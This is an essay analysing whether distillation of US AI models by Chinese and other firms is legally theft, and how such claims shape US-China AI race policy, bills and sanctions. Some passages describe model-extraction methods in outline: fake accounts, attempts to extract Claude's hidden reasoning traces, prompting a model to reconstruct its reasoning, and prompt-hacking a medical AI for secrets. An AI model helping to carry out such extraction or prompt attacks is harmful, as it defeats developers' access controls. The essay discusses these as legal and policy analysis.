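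Under federal law, as in Ding's case, the owner of a trade secret must have protected the information, and it must be valuable because others don't know it and can't easily find it out. Acquiring it is illegal only if someone used improper means, such as theft, bribery, misrepresentation, electronic espionage or breach of a duty of secrecy.

A model's weights probably qualify as trade secrets, but a distiller never gets the weights. Sarah Tishler, a trade-secret litigator, writes in Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* that weights comfortably qualify, while the legal blog Written Description (2025) says only that they "potentially" do.

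A company that distills a lab's model gets the model's answers, which the lab sells to almost anyone who opens an account. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, argues that this makes the answers hard to treat as secret. The terms of service don't help much, because they limit how customers may use the answers but generally don't require customers to keep them confidential, and people post ChatGPT's answers online every day.

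A lab could claim instead that the secret is everything the model has learned, taken as a whole. Tishler quotes a version of this theory, which is probably the best one the labs have for ordinary answers. But the distiller doesn't obtain this learning in the form that the lab keeps secret. It trains a student model with different weights to behave like the teacher, whose behavior every customer can already see.

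The claim about value has a similar weakness. An article in Just Security argues that labs can recover their investment only if their models' abilities remain proprietary. That may be true, but an ability can be valuable because nobody else has it, even if it isn't secret. For example, a patented drug is valuable because competitors aren't allowed to sell it, even though its formula is public.

### Reverse engineering and false accounts

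US law also allows reverse engineering, which means studying a product to work out how it is made. The federal definition of "improper means" expressly excludes it, so a company may buy a competitor's machine, take it apart and build its own version. An inventor who wants more protection can apply for a patent, which lasts for a limited time and requires publishing the invention. A distiller does something similar to reverse engineering when it buys access to a model, studies its behavior and builds a competing one.

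Legal Layer's *When Does Distilling GPT Become Theft?* objects that the reverse engineering defense protects someone who owns the product outright, not someone who accepted terms of use and then broke them. Tishler considers it an open question whether breaking the terms counts as improper means. The objection is reasonable, but the statute refers to breaking a duty to maintain secrecy, which is different from breaking a promise not to train a rival model.

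The labs have a stronger case when distillers use false accounts, because trade-secret law lists misrepresentation as an improper means. But the distiller must still have obtained a secret through the lie. Someone who buys a newspaper under a false name has lied to the publisher but has not taken its trade secrets.

### Compulife v. Newman

In the nearest precedent, Compulife sold software that produced life insurance quotes from a secret database of rates, and anyone could also get quotes on its website. Some competitors had a hacker run a bot that collected as many as 43.5 million quotes from the site. A trial judge ruled against Compulife's claim over the scraping because each quote was available to the public.

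In *Compulife Software Inc. v. Moses Newman* (2020), the Eleventh Circuit disagreed with the lower court. It reasoned that taking enough public insurance quotes must at some point amount to taking the database, and that using a bot to collect more than any person could might be improper. It compared this to an older case in which photographers flew over a DuPont plant and took pictures that could reveal a secret process. The court did not decide whether Compulife's competitors had acted improperly, and sent the case back for a second trial.

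Compulife won that trial. In *Compulife Software, Inc. v. Moses Newman* (Brasher, 2024), the same appeals court upheld an award of about $184,000 in compensation and twice that in punitive damages. The court did not know what share of the database the competitors had taken, but it accepted that they had taken enough to become a competitive threat, partly because Compulife's sales fell afterward.

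Tishler thinks a court could easily extend this reasoning to distillation through false accounts, whereas Sokhansanj thinks the case marks the outer limit of trade-secret law and that distillation falls beyond it. Sokhansanj has the better argument for ordinary answers, because no number of Claude's answers would give someone its weights. Insurance quotes come almost directly from Compulife's database, so someone who collects enough of them has much of what the company kept secret.

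The defendants in *Compulife* also never argued that they had reverse-engineered anything, so the court did not consider the defense a distiller would be most likely to raise. In the 2024 ruling, Brasher stressed that scraping can be legitimate and that these defendants had copied Compulife's code to make theirs work. A lab could argue that a distiller's use of false accounts is comparable deception. But the ruling binds federal courts only in Alabama, Florida and Georgia, while OpenAI and Anthropic are in California. In *A Closer Look at a Troubling Anti-Scraping Ruling from Spring*, McCarthy (2020) contrasted the court's 2020 ruling in the case with two appeals court decisions from around that time that had limited liability for scraping under a different law.

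### Hidden reasoning

Hidden reasoning is a much better candidate for a trade secret, because labs keep it from customers and a rival can use it to train a reasoning model. Sokhansanj accepts that the case would be different if distillers could obtain it in full, but wrote in July 2026 that there was no evidence of this. That now looks less certain, because Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that in October Anthropic alleged large-scale attempts to extract Claude's reasoning traces. In response, the company restricted customers' ability to edit a conversation's history.

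DeepSeek allegedly asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer. It is less clear that this method took secrets, because Claude would have written a new explanation.

A lab would also have to persuade a court that tricking a model is an improper means. A similar question arose in February 2025, when OpenEvidence, whose AI answers doctors' medical questions, sued its Canadian competitor Pathway for allegedly extracting secrets from OpenEvidence's model. Patently-O's *OpenEvidence v. Pathway* (2025) expected the case to test whether this was theft or reverse engineering. Lawyers quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Trade Secrets Law Is Awkward Fit in AI Prompt-Hacking Lawsuit* doubted that asking an AI to reveal secrets would be improper by itself, but thought the alleged use of stolen credentials might be. Sokhansanj mentions a recent suit over jailbreaking, apparently this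 one, that settled before any ruling on the merits.

### Contract, fraud, computer access and copyright

Breach of contract is the simplest claim. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict customers from using their models' answers to train competing models, so a customer who accepts those terms and then violates them has breached the contract. This is a private dispute, usually handled by closing the account and suing for damages. Suing a company in China is difficult, and a company that bought access from a reseller may argue that it never accepted the terms.

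Fraud requires a lie that obtains something of value. A Chinese lab that poses as an American customer has lied about a fact that matters to the seller. Paying for the model's answers may not be a defense, because the Supreme Court held in *Kousisis v. United States* (2025) that lying to win a deal can be federal fraud even if the liar didn't intend the victim to lose money. Prosecutors would still have to show that access to a model counts as property.

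The main US law on unauthorized computer access is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that people who are allowed to access information do not violate the act by using it for a forbidden purpose. A customer with a valid account who trains a rival model is therefore probably safe from liability under the act, but a company that returns under a false name after the lab has banned it is not. Sokhansanj compares the banned company's conduct to *United States v. Cuomo*, in which an appeals court upheld the convictions of people who entered others' credentials on a state website to get protected records.

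Distillers might cite a case in which hiQ, a data company, scraped public LinkedIn profiles even after LinkedIn had blocked it. According to Proskauer's *Court Rules That Scraping of Public Data by Competitor Constitutes Trade Secret*, an appeals court found serious questions about whether this broke the computer access law. But anyone could view those profiles without logging in, whereas Claude's customers need an account.

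Copyright is the weakest claim because it protects only works by human authors, and a model is not a human author. The US Copyright Office confirmed in January 2025 that writing a prompt generally isn't enough to make a person the author of the answer. According to Fenwick's *DeepSeek, Model Distillation, and the Future of AI IP Protection*, the office also rejected arguments that foreign distillation was a reason to change the law.

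### Some harder cases

Suppose an accounting firm pays for ChatGPT in its own name, saves 5,000 answers about tax forms, and uses them to train a small model for its staff. OpenAI's terms, as Tishler quotes them, prohibit using answers to develop "imitation frontier AI models", and a small tax model may not count as one. Even if the firm broke the terms, OpenAI would have little legal claim beyond breach of contract.

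A company that opens thousands of false accounts is in a worse legal position. *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* (Johnson, 2026) reports Anthropic's claim that Alibaba used 25,000 of them. A company that did this and opened new accounts whenever the lab closed the old ones would have broken the lab's terms and might have committed fraud and unauthorized access. The number of accounts is good evidence that the company knew it was unwelcome, but it doesn't make the model's answers secret.

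A company could avoid using false accounts by buying chatbot conversations that other people have saved. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, says this is harder to stop than direct attacks. If programmers sell records of their own sessions, the buyer has not lied to anyone and may not have accepted any terms. A buyer who gets the records from a reseller that used false accounts faces more legal risk, because trade-secret law can hold someone liable if they knew or had reason to know that another person used improper means. The clearest trade secrets in such records may belong to the customers, who paste their employers' unpublished code into chatbots.

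American companies distill too. At the 2026 trial of his lawsuit against OpenAI, Elon Musk testified that xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models and that using other AIs to validate one's own was standard practice. Validation means testing a model against another's answers without training on them. It looks the same as distillation from the outside, as Tishler points out, so OpenAI would have to prove that its answers had reached xAI's training data. The trade-secret fight between the companies has been over employees, not distillation. The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026) reports that a judge dismissed xAI's suit again in June because xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced a former xAI engineer to take its secrets.

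If distillation is trade-secret theft, it is also theft when an American company does it, because the definition of a trade secret does not depend on the buyer's nationality. Nationality does matter for export controls and the labs' regional restrictions.

### The charge of hypocrisy

Anthropic got little sympathy online when it accused the Chinese labs in February 2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, notes that five months earlier the company had agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, in a case over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Critics say that the American labs trained on other people's work without asking or paying and now object when someone trains on theirs.

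The labs reply that training on published text is fair use, a legal exception that allows some copying without permission. Two judges have partly agreed. In June 2025 William Alsup, who had sentenced Levandowski, ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use but that building a library of pirated copies was not. That same week Vince Chhabria, the judge in Ding's case, ruled for Meta, though he warned that training on books without permission would often be illegal. Both rulings relied partly on a lack of evidence that the models reproduced the books. Beck Reed Riden describes a later experiment in which researchers fine-tuned models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek and got them to reproduce as much as 85% to 90% of some books.

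The labs can also say that distillers lied about who they were, broke a contract, and built a direct substitute for the product they had copied. Reading a public web page is different, since visitors may have agreed to nothing. But the difference is only partial. Anthropic has also been sued over scraping Reddit, and downloading a pirated book is no better than opening a false account. Writers also worry about substitutes for their work.

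Copyright law may treat the two kinds of training differently for another reason. By October 2026, a federal appeals court had ruled against a defunct startup that used content from Westlaw, a legal research service, to build a research tool. People wrote the Westlaw material, so copyright could protect it. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the court said the case was not about generative AI, but lawyers expected others to test its reasoning in generative AI cases almost immediately.

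A company that infringed copyrights can still be a victim of fraud, so hypocrisy by the labs would not make distillation legal. The charge of hypocrisy is more relevant to proposals to give the labs new rights over their models' answers. Sokhansanj argues that the labs built their models on shared human knowledge, open-source software and published research. If Congress let them own their models' answers, they would gain control over training that they deny to the people whose writing they trained on.

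### From breach of terms to theft

Anthropic's February accusation was mainly about fraudulent accounts and violations of its terms of service and regional restrictions, although the company also called the extraction illicit. By April, members of Congress were calling model extraction theft. Representative Bill Huizenga described it as "theft of U.S. intellectual property" (Michigan Public, 2026), and the House Select Committee on China used the word in the title *Moolenaar Supports Trump Administration's Actions to Stop China's AI Theft*.

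Huizenga's bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), uses the word "theft" in its title, but its text is more careful. It defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorized extraction of a closed model's capabilities to build or improve another model. The extraction must involve getting around access controls, using false credentials, or breaking terms that prohibit such training, so breaking the terms is enough on its own. The bill would create a public list of foreign offenders and allow sanctions against them. It would not cover an American company that did the same thing, or change the definition of a trade secret.

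The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 43–0, according to IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*. The Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) supports the general approach but calls the definition too broad because it relies heavily on terms of service, which the labs write themselves. It also says existing laws on trade secrets and computer access are probably not enough against large-scale extraction. That is a reason for a new law, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that distillation is already plainly theft. In October, Johnson's *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026) reported on a milder bill that would have a federal standards agency develop guidance on the attacks.

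Executive branch officials have often avoided calling all distillation theft. In July, Kratsios distinguished legitimate distillation from covert campaigns "aimed at stealing proprietary U.S. technology". In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions for distillation that would "cross the line into IP theft", which implies that some distillation does not.

News reports often dropped such distinctions. CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft* (2026) said the September advisory alleged theft of trade secrets, but the passage it quoted accused the companies of extracting "restricted proprietary functionalities and capabilities". The headline of Kelley (2026), *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*, also named China instead of the companies. In April, Axios had presented the distillation accusations and Ding's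 indictment as part of one long history of Chinese theft. Bloomberg News used the plainer word "copying" in its headline, *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026).

Calling distillation theft has legal consequences. IAPS recommended that the government consider punishing distillers under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which the State Department later used in response to Ding's theft. That law applies to theft of trade secrets, so the government would have to take the position that distillation qualifies, but it would not have to convince a jury first. Sokhansanj warns that this position could spread into private lawsuits and give the labs a new property right that Congress never debated.

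Treating distillation as trade-secret theft could also affect American companies that use Chinese models. Johnson reports that in April two House committee chairs opened an inquiry into this practice and referred to "stolen capabilities" in models that anyone can download. If a court agreed that the capabilities were stolen trade secrets, a startup that built its product on Kimi K3 and had reason to know where they came from could face a claim, even if it had never sent Claude a prompt.

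## How theft claims are used in arguments about the race with China

American officials and companies were calling AI a race with China years before they accused any Chinese company of copying an American model. People have since used the theft claims to argue that the United States should move faster, that its chip controls are working, that it should cut off China's access to American technology, and that racing achieves little because rivals soon copy the leader. These arguments depend on conflicting assumptions about how much Chinese companies need to copy.

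### Race rhetoric before the incidents

In 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published a plan to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of losing an AI race to this plan. Companies soon used those fears to seek government funding and oppose restrictions. According to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook told the Senate that restricting American work in areas such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead.

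Race language was already common enough in November 2017 for two Cambridge researchers to write a paper about it. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh accepted that this language reflected some real changes, including China's new goals and companies' competition for scarce researchers. But they warned that race talk, like an actual race, could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely. CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) similarly argued that the idea of an AI arms race was a mistaken view of the risks and created new ones.

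The US National Security Commission on AI, led by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, wrote in 2021 that China's "plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". It recommended a fivefold increase in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. In October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) calls those controls a decisive shift because they directly targeted the computing power behind frontier AI.

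None of the incidents later cited against China could have caused these steps. The OpenAI breach happened in early 2023 and stayed secret until July 2024, prosecutors charged Ding in March 2024, and OpenAI publicly accused DeepSeek in January 2025. But American complaints about Chinese theft in other industries are much older and probably made the race argument easier to believe.

### Moving faster

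David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, used DeepSeek's R1 to argue for fewer rules. He said that R1 "shows that the race was very competitive" and that President Trump had been right to rescind President Biden's executive order on AI, which had "hamstrung American AI companies". The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) collect similar statements in *The AI Race Isn't Real*. Senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where imperfect alignment means that AI systems don't always do what people want.

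This conclusion rests on the beliefs that China is close behind, that American rules substantially slow American companies, that moving faster would preserve the lead, and that the lead is worth the added danger. R1 supports only the first. It provided no evidence that Biden's order, which required basic safety reporting, had slowed anyone down.

Unlike Sacks, Cruz and Hegseth in these remarks, Representative Pat Harrigan relied on claims of theft when he told Johnson why he was sponsoring a bill on distillation. He put the American lead at six to 12 months and called it "incredibly expensive" to maintain. He suspects that China has chosen to stay that far behind and to "distill and steal" for 5% to 10% of what American companies spend. If the American AI market then falters, he said, China can invest the money it saved and "leapfrog us".

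Harrigan was asking for better defenses against distillation, not faster AI development. But he gave a reason to think that a country that copies could also overtake the one it copies from, and anyone who cites theft to argue for faster development would need such a reason.

### Borrowed progress and chip controls

Anthropic drew nearly the opposite conclusion from distillation. In its February 2026 report on DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, it argued that people were wrong to take the rapid progress of Chinese labs as proof that export controls had failed, because this progress depended "in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models". On this view, the American lead is larger than it looks, and chip controls are holding back Chinese labs that would otherwise need less help from American models.

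Anthropic was answering arguments like Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), which appeared nine days after R1. Brookings suggested that the controls might be speeding up China's progress by forcing its engineers to use limited computing power more efficiently. If much of that progress came from copying, R1 would be weaker evidence for this theory.

But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already defended export controls without mentioning theft in his main argument. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in January 2025, he argued that DeepSeek's low costs were roughly what anyone should have expected. He estimated that the cost of training a model of a given quality fell about fourfold each year, so matching the best American models from a year earlier should cost a quarter as much. He judged V3 to be worse than those models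 by about a factor of two on the same scale, so one-eighth of their cost would have been normal.

Amodei credited DeepSeek with "genuine and impressive innovations" and called its staff "very talented engineers". In a footnote he took no position on the distillation reports and accepted the company's account of how it had trained its models. He based his case for export controls on future AI, because he expected systems smarter than almost all people to need millions of chips, probably in 2026 or 2027. He argued that China could smuggle tens of thousands of chips but could hardly hide purchases worth tens of billions of dollars.

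Amodei's essay and Anthropic's report, published 13 months apart, defend the same policy with different accounts of Chinese progress. They don't strictly contradict each other, because the report covers more companies and later models, and its phrase "in significant part" allows that good engineering also contributed. Together, they imply that the United States needs controls to hold Chinese engineers back if they are as good as they appear, and that the controls are working if they are not. Someone who accepts both arguments will support the controls regardless of how much Chinese companies rely on distillation.

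A better test is what happens to Chinese labs when they lose access to American models or chips. Some early evidence appeared in late November 2026, when The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, that month but fell behind schedule. One person familiar with the matter attributed the delay partly to better American safeguards against distillation. Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing power.

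This is better evidence than a count of queries, because it concerns what a lab could not do without the answers. But it comes from anonymous sources, and because the delay lasted a few weeks and had several causes, it is weak evidence of the size of the effect. That same week, Z.AI also released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, and said a new design let it match models about three or four times as large. If that is right, the company had other ways to improve. Moonshot's forecast supports chip controls more directly, but it is about computing power and would make sense even if Moonshot had never distilled anything.

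### Cutting off access

*How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened in July to sanction Chinese labs that had built their models on "theft". Bessent said the government was "finding watermarks of our U.S. large language models" in many Chinese models. In the technical sense, a watermark is a hidden pattern that a company puts in its model's text. Finding one in a Chinese model's answers would be much stronger evidence of copying than the model calling itself Claude. But Bessent may have been using the word loosely, and Fedasiuk mentions no published examples.

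Anyone arguing for cutting off access has to show that copying helps China substantially, that the proposed measure would reduce copying, and that the benefit would outweigh the harm to Americans. The second step is easy to overlook. Chip controls limit the training a lab can do with the answers it collects. Sanctions make it harder for the lab to raise money and buy supplies. A ban on Chinese models in the United States takes American customers away from their makers. None of these measures stops an engineer in Beijing from buying Claude's answers through a reseller. Preventing that depends mostly on how well Anthropic checks its accounts.

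Supporters of legislation on model extraction sometimes exaggerate how far distillation replaces training. FDD Action (2026), a Washington advocacy group, endorsed Huizenga's bill on model extraction because it "closes a loophole through which China circumvents AI chip export controls", and described China as distilling American models instead of training its own. A distiller still needs chips to train its own model, so distillation weakens the chip controls but does not circumvent them.

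Some of the reasons for denying access have little to do with copying. Maldonado (2026), in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, names three dangers of large-scale distillation: foreign competitors save on research, their military and intelligence services gain new abilities, and the copied models may lack the original's safeguards. Only the first depends on copying, because a strong Chinese model without safeguards would be just as dangerous if its developers had invented everything themselves.

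Fedasiuk favors sanctions on labs that commit fraud on an industrial scale, but he expects that ending their distillation would "slow, not stop, Chinese progress". He describes two camps in Washington. One wants to restrict or ban Chinese models in American infrastructure and cites theft as one of several reasons. The other, which includes many software developers who use the models, says nothing improper happened. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said American companies should "absolutely" use Chinese models that beat American ones on price. One can reject both camps' positions, because a company can have committed fraud and still have released a model that is safe and useful to American programmers.

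### Slowing down or coordinating

Arbel and Tokson think copying is a reason not to race. They write that AI knowledge is "leaky" and that "racing ahead often accelerates competitors rather than leaving them behind". Their best example doesn't depend on theft. OpenAI revealed little about its methods when it released o1 in September 2024, but other labs learned from the release that training a model to reason at length worked, so they knew what to aim for. DeepSeek released R1 four months later.

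They think distillation and espionage make leads even shorter, and they cite Anthropic's count of fraudulent accounts and "at least one known breach" of a major AI company, presumably OpenAI in 2023. Nobody has publicly tied that breach to a state, so it is poor evidence of espionage, but it does support their simpler point that the companies' secrets are hard to keep.

Arbel and Tokson also consider the objection that some leads last. The United States has kept its advantage in stealth aircraft for decades, and only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, supplies the most advanced machines for printing chips. They reply that these leads depend on factories, huge investments and practical know-how, whereas AI methods spread through papers, public products and people who change jobs. Their reply is less convincing for the part of AI that depends on chips and data centers, and they acknowledge that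 a durable lead probably requires investment in both.

The larger exception is AI that improves itself. If the leader's AI greatly speeds up its own development, a lead of a few months could grow before anyone copied the result. Arbel and Tokson doubt this because returns on research usually diminish and electricity and hardware would limit growth. Amodei thinks self-improvement might make a temporary lead durable. Past thefts can't settle this disagreement because it is about the future of AI research.

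*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) makes a related case against racing to build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). It proposes an international system that includes China, with safety standards, verification methods and controls on computing power. Theft claims support this proposal by suggesting that nobody can keep a lead for long, but they also weaken it by making China look like a partner that would cheat. An agreement between rivals would need to let each side check the other's computing power without relying on trust.

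### Where the premises conflict

Each conclusion needs its own answers about how much Chinese labs depend on copying and what would happen to the American lead.

| Conclusion | Chinese labs' dependence on copying | The American lead |
|---|---|---|
| Move faster | Low enough that they could overtake | Grows, or becomes more valuable, if America speeds up |
| Chip controls are working | High enough to explain much of their apparent success | Would be longer without the copying |
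| Cut off access | High enough that losing it would hurt | Lasts longer once the copying stops |
| Slow down or coordinate | Less important than how quickly knowledge spreads by any route | Is short even if America speeds up |

A simple model makes the conflict clearer. Suppose a Chinese lab only copies, and reaches every level of ability *d* months after the American leader. If *L*(*t*) is the leader's ability at time *t*, the copier's is *L*(*t* − *d*). The copier never overtakes the leader as long as the leader keeps improving. If the leader improves by *r* points a month, the gap stays at *rd* points.

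Suppose the leader gains one point a month and the copier is six months behind, so the gap is six points. If the leader doubles its speed, the gap grows to 12 points, but the lead is still six months. The wider gap matters if an advantage in ability is useful immediately, for example in finding weaknesses in software. But speeding up doesn't help someone who wants more time before China has the same technology, because the copier also reaches each level of ability sooner.

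The model also gives an unexpected reason to slow down. If America halves its speed, its lead over a pure copier stays at six months, because the copier has to slow down too. Slowing is much riskier if the Chinese lab can make progress of its own. People who say Chinese progress is mostly copied therefore have less reason to fear a slower pace than people who think Chinese labs are strong competitors.

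Labs copy some things and invent others, so a country could copy today and overtake later. Harrigan's account avoids a contradiction by assuming that China is holding back, which requires it to have enough researchers and chips in reserve to beat the American labs once it starts trying. If China has those reserves, chip controls are not holding it back very much, and copying is a way to save money. If it doesn't, cutting off distillation would hurt it more, but the threat to "leapfrog" is weaker. A speaker who defends chip controls with the largest plausible estimate of China's dependence can't consistently switch to the smallest when warning that China is about to win.

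### The June 2026 hearing and the distillation bills

On June 25, 2026, the House Select Committee on China held a hearing on economic espionage and Chinese influence in state and local government. Magnier (2026), in *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI*, reports that David Shedd, a former acting director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, described a "highly strategic, highly accelerated and multifaceted effort" to steal Western secrets. He said the campaign combined hacking, human spies, academic work and commercial investment, and had been instrumental in China's economic and military rise.

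The claim covers decades and many industries, and AI is the newest target. A long record of theft in other industries makes theft from an AI lab more likely, but it can't prove what happened in a particular case. At the time of the hearing, the judge had not yet thrown out Ding's espionage convictions.

Some witnesses and lawmakers objected to broad measures against Chinese students, researchers, property owners and private companies. John Yang, the president of Asian Americans Advancing Justice, a civil rights group, told the committee to use "a scalpel, not a sledgehammer". The objectors agreed that the United States should check aggressive efforts to take its secrets, but disagreed about how many people a response should affect.

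By then, Congress had begun work on distillation itself. Huizenga's bill, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in April, states that model extraction gives foreign adversaries a "short cut" to advanced AI. As introduced, it would give the State Department 180 days to determine which foreign companies had extracted American models and which resellers had helped them. A government committee would then vote on adding offenders to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organizations that need a license to receive American goods. The president could also freeze offenders' assets.

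The bill lists model weights and architectures among the things that extraction attacks acquire, although a company that distills a model through ordinary queries gets neither. The Entity List vote would cover only attacks that took place after the State Department finished its assessment, but it would be due 30 days after the deadline for that assessment. The first vote might therefore cover about a month of conduct and leave out the campaigns that prompted the bill, although the president could still freeze assets over older attacks.

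Just Security reported that Congress might attach the bill to the annual defense authorization. It had apparently not become law by November 15, when Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, urged Congress to pass it. Hansen argued that the bill would give the United States extra time to develop its models safely, which is a different use of the lead from Sacks's.

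In October, Harrigan and his Democratic cosponsor, George Whitesides, proposed a milder bill that would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology define distillation attacks and write voluntary guidance against those from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Whitesides, like Hansen, presented security as a way to gain time, saying that each month without theft is "a month we gain to build the safeguards this technology needs". Harrigan fears being overtaken, and although both men support the same bill, their reasons would lead to different choices about how quickly to build the next model.

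The executive branch has mostly promised help and threatened penalties. The April White House memo committed the government to sharing information with AI companies and to "explore a range of measures" against distillers. In September, the NSA, CISA and the FBI advised companies to subtly alter the answers they give suspected distillers to make the data less valuable.

Officials have also held back from restricting Chinese firms. In June, Stan (2026) reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that a government panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, but that the Trump administration had delayed the step to avoid friction with Beijing. OpenAI and Anthropic had both accused DeepSeek of distillation by then, so the accusations evidently did not outweigh diplomatic concerns.

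### Who gains from each argument

Companies that want fewer rules gain most from the argument for speed. Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China in OpenAI's comments on the administration's AI plan. OpenAI cited competition with China in support of every proposal, including looser copyright limits on training data. In 2024, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a California bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI".

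Anthropic gains from the claim that Chinese progress is borrowed, because it makes Anthropic's own models look harder to match and supports controls on its competitors. Sellers of closed models would also gain if the government restricted cheap Chinese alternatives. Nvidia has the opposite interest, because it would sell more chips without export controls. It called the controls "misguided" and said that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world".

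Critics of the race have interests too. Transformer disclosed that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, had also funded RAND and another research center that helped shape the Biden administration's policy of containing China. Coefficient Giving therefore funded some advocates of chip controls and some critics of the race story. Chinese companies would benefit if American ones slowed down alone. A speaker's interest is a good reason to ask for evidence, but we can't use it to judge whether the claim is true. Anthropic, for example, would have wanted to stop distillation whether it sped up Chinese progress by a week or a year.

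### Critics and defenders of the race framing

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who helped write the 2018 paper, has since become a much stronger critic. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes his conclusion that the story of a race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a passage, apparently from his 2025 work, that calls the story "a fiction" in important respects. The passage argues that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and that the real race to AGI is mainly between American companies.

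According to a Transformer article that draws on a paper written with Ó hÉigeartaigh, China's most detailed national plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence and focuses on using AI throughout the economy. In the five-year plan released in March 2026, the government promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. It has also made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, a step that a state project to build AGI would probably need.

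These are good reasons to doubt that Beijing is running a crash program, though a government might not announce one. They apply less to Chinese companies, where several chief executives have said they want to build AGI. Transformer answers that Chinese labs invest far less. It compares the roughly $2 billion that Zhipu, now Z.AI, had raised with Microsoft's $13 billion investment in OpenAI. That comparison leaves out Alibaba and other large Chinese companies that can pay for AI from their existing businesses.

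People who think the contest is real can cite China's leaders. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Xi Jinping telling the Politburo in April 2025 that AI was "a strategic technology" and urging officials to master advanced chips and basic software. Xi also warned of "unprecedented risks", so the speech supports both competition and caution. Amodei argues that if the two countries had equally powerful AI, China could devote more of its talent and money to military uses and might take a commanding lead. His argument doesn't depend on China's present plans.

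The two sides are often arguing about different claims. Xi's speech is evidence that China wants to be strong in AI, which few critics deny. Ó hÉigeartaigh objects to the further claim that both countries are sprinting toward a single prize. If the accusations are right, the distillation campaigns show that Chinese companies want to catch up and will break American companies' rules to do it. The campaigns fit a strategy of making good, cheap products at least as well as they fit a sprint to superintelligence, since a lab that depends on another lab's released models expects to finish behind it.

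Critics also worry that talk of a race could help cause one. The first line of the White House's 2025 AI plan says America seeks "global dominance", and Chinese leaders who read that have reason to prepare for a race they had not intended to run. Defenders of the rhetoric could answer that if China is already preparing, restraint could leave the US unprepared. Deciding between these views requires evidence about what Chinese officials believed before the American statements, and little of that is public.

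### Cause or examples

A timeline helps to separate statements that incidents might have caused from statements that came first.

| Date | Incident, court decision or AI release | Race statement or policy |
|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | | China's AI plan, the National Security Commission's report, the October 2022 chip controls |
| 2024 | Ding charged (March), OpenAI breach revealed (July) | *Situational Awareness* (June), a congressional commission's call for an AGI program |
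| January 2025 | R1 released (January 20), then OpenAI's accusation | Trump revokes Biden's AI order (January 20) |
| July 2025 | | White House plan, "Winning the Race" |
| January–February 2026 | Ding convicted, Anthropic accuses three Chinese labs | |
| April 2026 | | Huizenga's bill and the White House memo |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 announced | Kratsios's accusation and Bessent's threat of sanctions |
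| August 2026 | Judge throws out Ding's espionage convictions | |
| October 2026 | | Sanctions over Ding's theft, Harrigan and Whitesides's bill |
| November 2026 | | New licensing rules for chips in overseas data centers |

The general claim that the US is in a race with China changed little after the incidents. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) quotes the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advised Congress in 2024 to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Altman had reportedly described a similar project in 2017, but as one China was pursuing. The 2025 White House plan compared AI to the space race. A sponsored article by a defense contractor and a think tank had made the same comparison after China's 2017 plan.

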